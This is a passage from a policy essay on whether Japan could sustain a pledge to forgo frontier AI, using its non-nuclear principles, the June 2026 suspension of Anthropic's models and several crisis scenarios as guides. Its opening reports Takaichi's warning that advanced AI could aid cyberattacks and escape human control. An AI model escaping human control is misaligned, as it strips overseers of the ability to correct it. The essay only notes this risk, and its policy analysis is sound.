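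Takaichi's own position is clearer. She joined the meeting online and warned that advanced AI could aid cyberattacks and escape human control, according to the Jiji Press report *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She wanted countries to discuss how to encourage innovation while dealing with the risks, and said Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon.

Japan also takes part in discussions of AI rules through the G7, whose leaders started the "Hiroshima process" on such rules when they met there in 2023. The G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI again on 20 October 2026. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), the chair's statement raised the option of a high-level expert group.

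Two more proposals followed in late November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, which his office said Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. Japan belongs to both the UN and the G20 and will have to take a position. Takaichi's online remarks to Macron's meeting suggest that she would support common tests and warnings, but give no sign that she would accept a limit on what Japan may build.

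### Where Japan stands now

Japanese policy points away from a pledge. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, encourages research and use and sets no fines for companies that ignore government guidance. On 10 July 2026 the government agreed on a draft of its second AI plan. Takaichi said then that high-performance AI was directly linked to national strength, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. She promised investment in AI for particular industries, defence and robots, including a development base for robots built in Japan. She also wanted to review the act so that the government could evaluate powerful models, and to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute. In June her government said it expected more than 370 trillion yen of public and private investment by 2040 in 17 fields, including AI and semiconductors, according to News On Japan's *Takaichi Government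 Targets 370 Trillion Yen Investment Push*.

The economy ministry has subsidised computing for Japanese model developers since 2024, but they train largely on Nvidia's chips, and many Japanese companies use American models. In November 2026 Japan joined the United States, Britain and others in an effort to secure AI supply chains (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, 2026). EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) seems to describe the same agreement, which it presents as protection against risks involving China. A promise not to produce frontier models would change little of what Japanese companies do today, but a promise not to host them would be far more disruptive, because American cloud companies already run AI services for Japanese customers from data centres in Japan.

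## Whether an AI pledge would hold under threat

A promise to forgo frontier AI would be easy to keep until Japan badly needed a frontier model. The country's nuclear history is the obvious guide to what would happen then, and the usual argument from it has three steps:

1. Japan's nuclear pledge has lasted because of five supports: American weapons as a substitute, treaty law with inspectors, the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a modest economic cost, and the fact that building a bomb is slow and visible.
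2. A pledge to forgo frontier AI would lack most of these supports.
3. It would therefore give way sooner.

The first step is an inference from one country. Japan has had all five supports only since it ratified the NPT in 1976, and it has not lost any of them, so nobody can say which are necessary. There is some direct evidence for two of them. Governments kept the port calls secret because they feared the public's reaction, which suggests that memory mattered, and officials who studied whether Japan should build a bomb found that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

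The first step also treats the three non-nuclear principles as a single pledge, when they have quite different supports.

| Support | No Japanese bomb | Non-introduction principle | AI pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute from an ally | American nuclear weapons | The same weapons, if they can stay outside Japan | American models, if access is reliable |
| Treaty law with inspection | Yes | No | Not yet |
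| Memory of a disaster | Yes | Yes, and it is the main support | No |
| Modest economic cost | Yes | Yes | Only for some forms of the pledge |
| Slow and visible breach | Yes | No, a submarine can dock within days and the United States won't say what it carries | Yes for training a model, no for copying one |

An AI pledge would resemble the non-introduction principle more than the promise not to build a bomb. That principle has kept its wording since 1967, although American ships probably broke it during the Cold War. The official text of an AI pledge could likewise stay intact while companies and ministries quietly used the frontier AI they needed.

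### Could American models serve as an umbrella?

Events in June 2026 showed Japan how dependable American AI is. In April, the American developer Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), Japan's three largest banks asked the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, for access when he visited Tokyo in May. Bessent told Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama that access would take about two weeks.

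On 2 June 2026, Satsuki Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions now had access to Anthropic's Mythos (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). They were among about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries that Anthropic added that day (Asia News Network, *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence*, 2026).

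On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later the American government barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

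Users in Japan therefore lost Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. What happened to Mythos is less clear. Japan had access to Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Yet Katayama told reporters on 24 June that Mythos was "currently suspended", according to the Financial Services Agency. *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか* ("Why did the US government halt frontier AI?"), from the Daiwa Institute of Research (新田 and 田邉, 2026), also says that Japanese banks testing the Preview had to rethink their plans. Perhaps the banks were about to move to Mythos 5, or perhaps Anthropic withheld the Preview as well.

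The loss did little harm. According to the Financial Services Agency, Katayama said on 16 June that a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" because Japan was still setting up its tests. OpenAI was already supplying a model that Katayama had described as comparable, and on 24 June Google offered the three banks a tool that finds and repairs flaws.

Two details should still worry a government that wanted to rely on American models. American organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). And Americans had lost the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need controls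 based on users' nationality. A company with such controls could cut off only foreigners, and an American president would then face far fewer complaints from voters and businesses at home.

Japan's access to Mythos rested on an understanding between two finance ministries and on private contracts, while the nuclear umbrella rests on a treaty and on the American forces stationed in Japan. Doubts about AI access would also spread faster than doubts about the umbrella, because a bank notices within minutes when its model stops working, but nobody tests a nuclear guarantee in peacetime.

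A supporter of a pledge can answer that relying on the United States for AI is less dangerous than relying on it for nuclear protection. If the nuclear guarantee failed once, a city could be destroyed. The June suspension was an inconvenience, and American companies had strong commercial reasons to end it. Japan could also use several suppliers, but all those Katayama named were American, and the US government could order all of them to stop. On 26 June, after talks with Washington, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

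American models could probably substitute for a country's own while relations were good. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement between Anthropic and the administration a "fragile truce", which is a poor basis for another country's security policy.

### Law and inspection

No treaty limits frontier AI, but Japan's nuclear pledge also began as national policy and was backed by a treaty only later. An AI pledge might develop the same way.

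The Atomic Energy Basic Act is a less encouraging precedent because the Diet passed it before Japan had a nuclear industry, so it took nothing from anyone. A law on frontier AI would restrict companies that already use the technology.

Inspection would work for only some clauses. On 13 June, the day after the American order, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of the model GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界* ("The limits of AI regulation shown by Fable 5's return"; 田邉 and 新田, 2026) reports that some experts rated it close to Mythos at security work. An inspector would have had no way to know whether someone in Japan with enough computers to run it had downloaded it that weekend.

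The Daiwa analysts compare this with encryption software, which the United States once controlled as a weapon. In the 1990s encryption spread over the internet, foreign companies sold equivalent products, and the controls stopped working. Encryption is a better comparison than plutonium for a promise not to possess frontier models.

### Whether an accident could create a Japanese aversion to AI

Japan has not experienced an AI disaster, and its people seem fairly relaxed about the technology. In a 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 47 per cent of Japanese respondents said AI products excited them and 31 per cent said they made them anxious (PR Times, *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives*, 2026). Ipsos (2026) found that 36 per cent of respondents in Australia were excited and 67 per cent were nervous, while 74 per cent in South Korea were excited.

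Public worry about AI could provide some support for a pledge. A 37-country survey described in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found pessimism about jobs and inequality alongside excitement about AI. But fear of losing a job is more a reason to want protection for workers than to forgo the technology while competitors use it. People's feelings about AI are also weak evidence of whether they would accept a pledge, just as support for the three non-nuclear principles is weak evidence of people's views on port calls by nuclear-armed ships.

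A serious accident could change opinion, as the Lucky Dragon incident did in 1954, but it would probably have to disrupt daily life as much as the fear of radioactive fish did. In June 2026 the chair of Japan's banking lobby warned that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if advanced AI seriously threatened the system, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). A week without those services would frighten many people who had never thought about AI.

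A real attack might not make voters want less AI, and they might well demand better AI defences. When the Mythos model alarmed the banks, they asked for it so that they could find their own flaws first.

The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 may be a closer guide to how an AI pledge would fare than Hiroshima, because it involved a technology that people used every day. Japan shut down all its reactors, and the government planned to give up nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. The next government dropped that plan, reactors began to restart in 2015, and in 2023 the cabinet backed building new ones. Public fear influenced policy, but its influence weakened as the cost of imported fuel rose. An aversion to AI would face the same pressure from the start, because people would be giving up something useful.

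### What abstaining would cost, and how fast

Giving up the bomb cost Japan little, since building one would have put its nuclear fuel supply and its alliance at risk.

Japan would also lose fairly little by giving up the training of frontier models, because it is well behind. 新田 and 田邉 read the government's first AI plan, of December 2025, as a decision to concentrate on robots and factories, where Japan has a better chance. Japan would lose more by giving up the use of frontier models. When Katayama welcomed access to Mythos on 3 June, she said it was essential that Japanese banks not fall behind foreign ones in security, according to the Financial Services Agency. Amari (2026) reports in *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* that by August the banks were working with Google and Anthropic on defences built around frontier models.

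The military value is harder to measure from public sources, but the American government's behaviour is a clue. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to relax its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Governments don't usually fight this hard over a tool they consider marginal. The dispute is evidence of what American officials want from AI, but only indirect evidence of how much AI would help Japan in a war.

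The disadvantage of abstaining would also grow quickly. A nuclear weapon from 1967 would still deter an attack today, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released its successor nine weeks later. A country that abstained from frontier AI would fall further behind every few months, so pressure to abandon the pledge would build even if its neighbours did nothing threatening.

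A country could break the pledge within hours by downloading somebody else's model. Training its own frontier model would take months, a large data centre and a lot of electricity, which outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing.

Being able to obtain a capable model quickly might help the wording of an AI pledge survive. A government that had to start building a bomb years before a war would be tempted to start early, whereas one that could obtain a capable model in an afternoon could keep its promise until the crisis came. Other countries would understand this and trust the promise less.

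### The case that an AI pledge would last longer

The best argument that an AI pledge would hold is that Japan depends on imported chips for AI, whereas it already has the plutonium for a bomb. Exporters can count the chips they sell, so a Japanese company that secretly gathered tens of thousands of them would have to explain where they went.

The count would help mainly with the promise not to train frontier models. Running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips, and those already in Japan would keep working for years. The count would also help only while the exporter wanted Japan to keep its promise. An American government that wanted a stronger ally against China might sell Japan the chips it needed to break the pledge.

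A second argument is that an AI pledge might be sturdier than the non-introduction principle because it would need a law from the start. The government is considering an exception to non-introduction, which has no law behind it, while the two principles protected by the Basic Act and the NPT have held.

This is plausible, but it rests on a few cases from one country, and there is another explanation for them. Few people in power wanted a Japanese bomb, so the law protecting the first two principles has never faced a determined government. An AI pledge would be harder to keep because many people in power would want frontier AI. The LDP alone holds more than two-thirds of the lower house, enough to pass an ordinary law over the upper house's objection. A statute would slow a determined government and force it to argue its case in public, but wouldn't stop it.

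### Three crises

Suppose Japan had adopted a pledge to forgo frontier AI some years ago. The table below shows which clause would probably come under strain first in each crisis, depending on how much Japan had promised. No country has been through crises quite like these, so the answers are guesses based on Japan's nuclear history and the events of June 2026.

| Form of the pledge | China uses frontier AI in a Taiwan crisis | The United States cuts off access | A neighbour is found cheating |
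|---|---|---|---|
| No production | None at first | Production, over years | Production, over years |
| No production or possession | Possession, if the military wants its own copy | Possession, within days | Possession |
| All three principles | Introduction, within days | Possession, within days | Introduction |
| All three, plus a ban on use | Use, almost at once | Possession or use, if Japan had made emergency exceptions | Use |

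**China uses frontier AI in a Taiwan crisis.** In this scenario, China is blockading Taiwan, and attackers using a frontier model are breaking into the systems of Japanese ports and power companies faster than engineers can repair them. If Japan has promised only not to train frontier models, the power companies can run the best available one in their own buildings. If Japan has also promised not to possess them, an American company can run the model for the power companies from a data centre near Tokyo.

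Under all three principles, the companies would have to send their source code and network plans abroad, through undersea cables that an enemy might cut. Even in peacetime, sending source code overseas had been "a major concern" for Japan's financial sector, so in June Katayama was pleased that Google had data centres in Japan. The government would probably let an American company bring the model in and call the arrangement temporary, much as Okada described a port call. A blockade could last for months, and the model would stay in Japan throughout.

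If Washington ordered American companies to block foreign users during a dispute over trade or troops, Japan's quickest replacement would be a Chinese model that anyone can download. Katayama said in June that Japan would have to weigh the risks of misuse if Chinese open-source products appeared. The government would have to choose between breaking the possession clause by adopting a rival's model and leaving its banks with weaker defences.

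Over a longer period, the production clause would weaken too. Five days after the June order, 新田 and 田邉 were already arguing that Japan might need to reconsider developing advanced models itself, and they quote Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, drawing a similar lesson for British investment. These were reactions to losing a model that had been public for three days, and a year without American models would surely produce a much stronger reaction.

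This crisis is the only case in which the strictest pledge, a ban on using frontier models, would be the easiest to keep. A country with such a ban would lose nothing, because it would have no access to cut off.

A neighbour could be caught cheating on an AI pledge only if it had made one too. If Japan had pledged alone, China could train any model it liked without breaking a promise. Under an international agreement, inspectors might discover that a Chinese company had secretly trained a model far above the limit.

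Japan would probably turn to the United States, as it did after the Chinese and North Korean nuclear tests, because it could not catch up with China alone. The United States would very likely resume training, Japan would ask to use the resulting models, and the debate would shift to where they could run. If South Korea cheated, the damage to Japan's production clause might be greater, because an American ally in the same position would have decided not to rely on American models.

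Inspectors might also suspect that a laboratory had a forbidden model without finding the file, and a Japanese government that already wanted to leave the agreement could treat their suspicion as proof.

### How to write a pledge that might last

Japan would do better to leave out the promise not to introduce foreign models. Japan would abandon that promise first in a war over Taiwan, and it would burden hospitals and banks every day while doing little to slow anyone's AI development. The one good reason to keep it is that a government with American model weights on its soil could seize them in an emergency and break the possession clause overnight. Keeping the weights encrypted, with the keys held abroad, would make that considerably harder.

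If Japan wanted the clause anyway, it should agree with the United States and the cloud companies on what counts as introduction before making the promise. Most of the trouble with the third nuclear principle comes from the lack of such an agreement.

The promises not to train or possess frontier models belong in a statute. Otherwise the cabinet could drop them by revising a strategy document, as it may do in December with the non-introduction principle. The statute should set a fixed limit on computing power, so that officials can't redefine "frontier" whenever a useful model appears.

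An AI law should also state its own exceptions, including the details that Okada's answer left open. It could allow the government to hold a forbidden model for 90 days to defend against a cyberattack, require a report to the Diet within a week, and let only the Diet extend the permission. A deadline matters more for a model than for a visiting submarine, because the submarine eventually has to leave.

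Before giving anything up, Japan would need a written American promise of access. At a minimum, the United States would have to treat Japanese organisations the same as American ones, give advance notice of any restriction and explain it. Katayama was still waiting for an official explanation four days after the June order. No agreement would bind a president who cited national security, so Japan would also need a reserve, such as older models below the limit that it could run by itself. The reserve would be worse than what attackers had, but Japan would be much better off with it than without it.

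Inspectors should concentrate on what they can count, for example by checking large data centres and tracing imported chips. The possession clause could apply only to organisations with enough chips to run a frontier model for many users. Some people would keep illegal copies at home. A pledge that tolerated this would be less strict than one that banned every copy, but Japan could show other countries that it was keeping its pledge.
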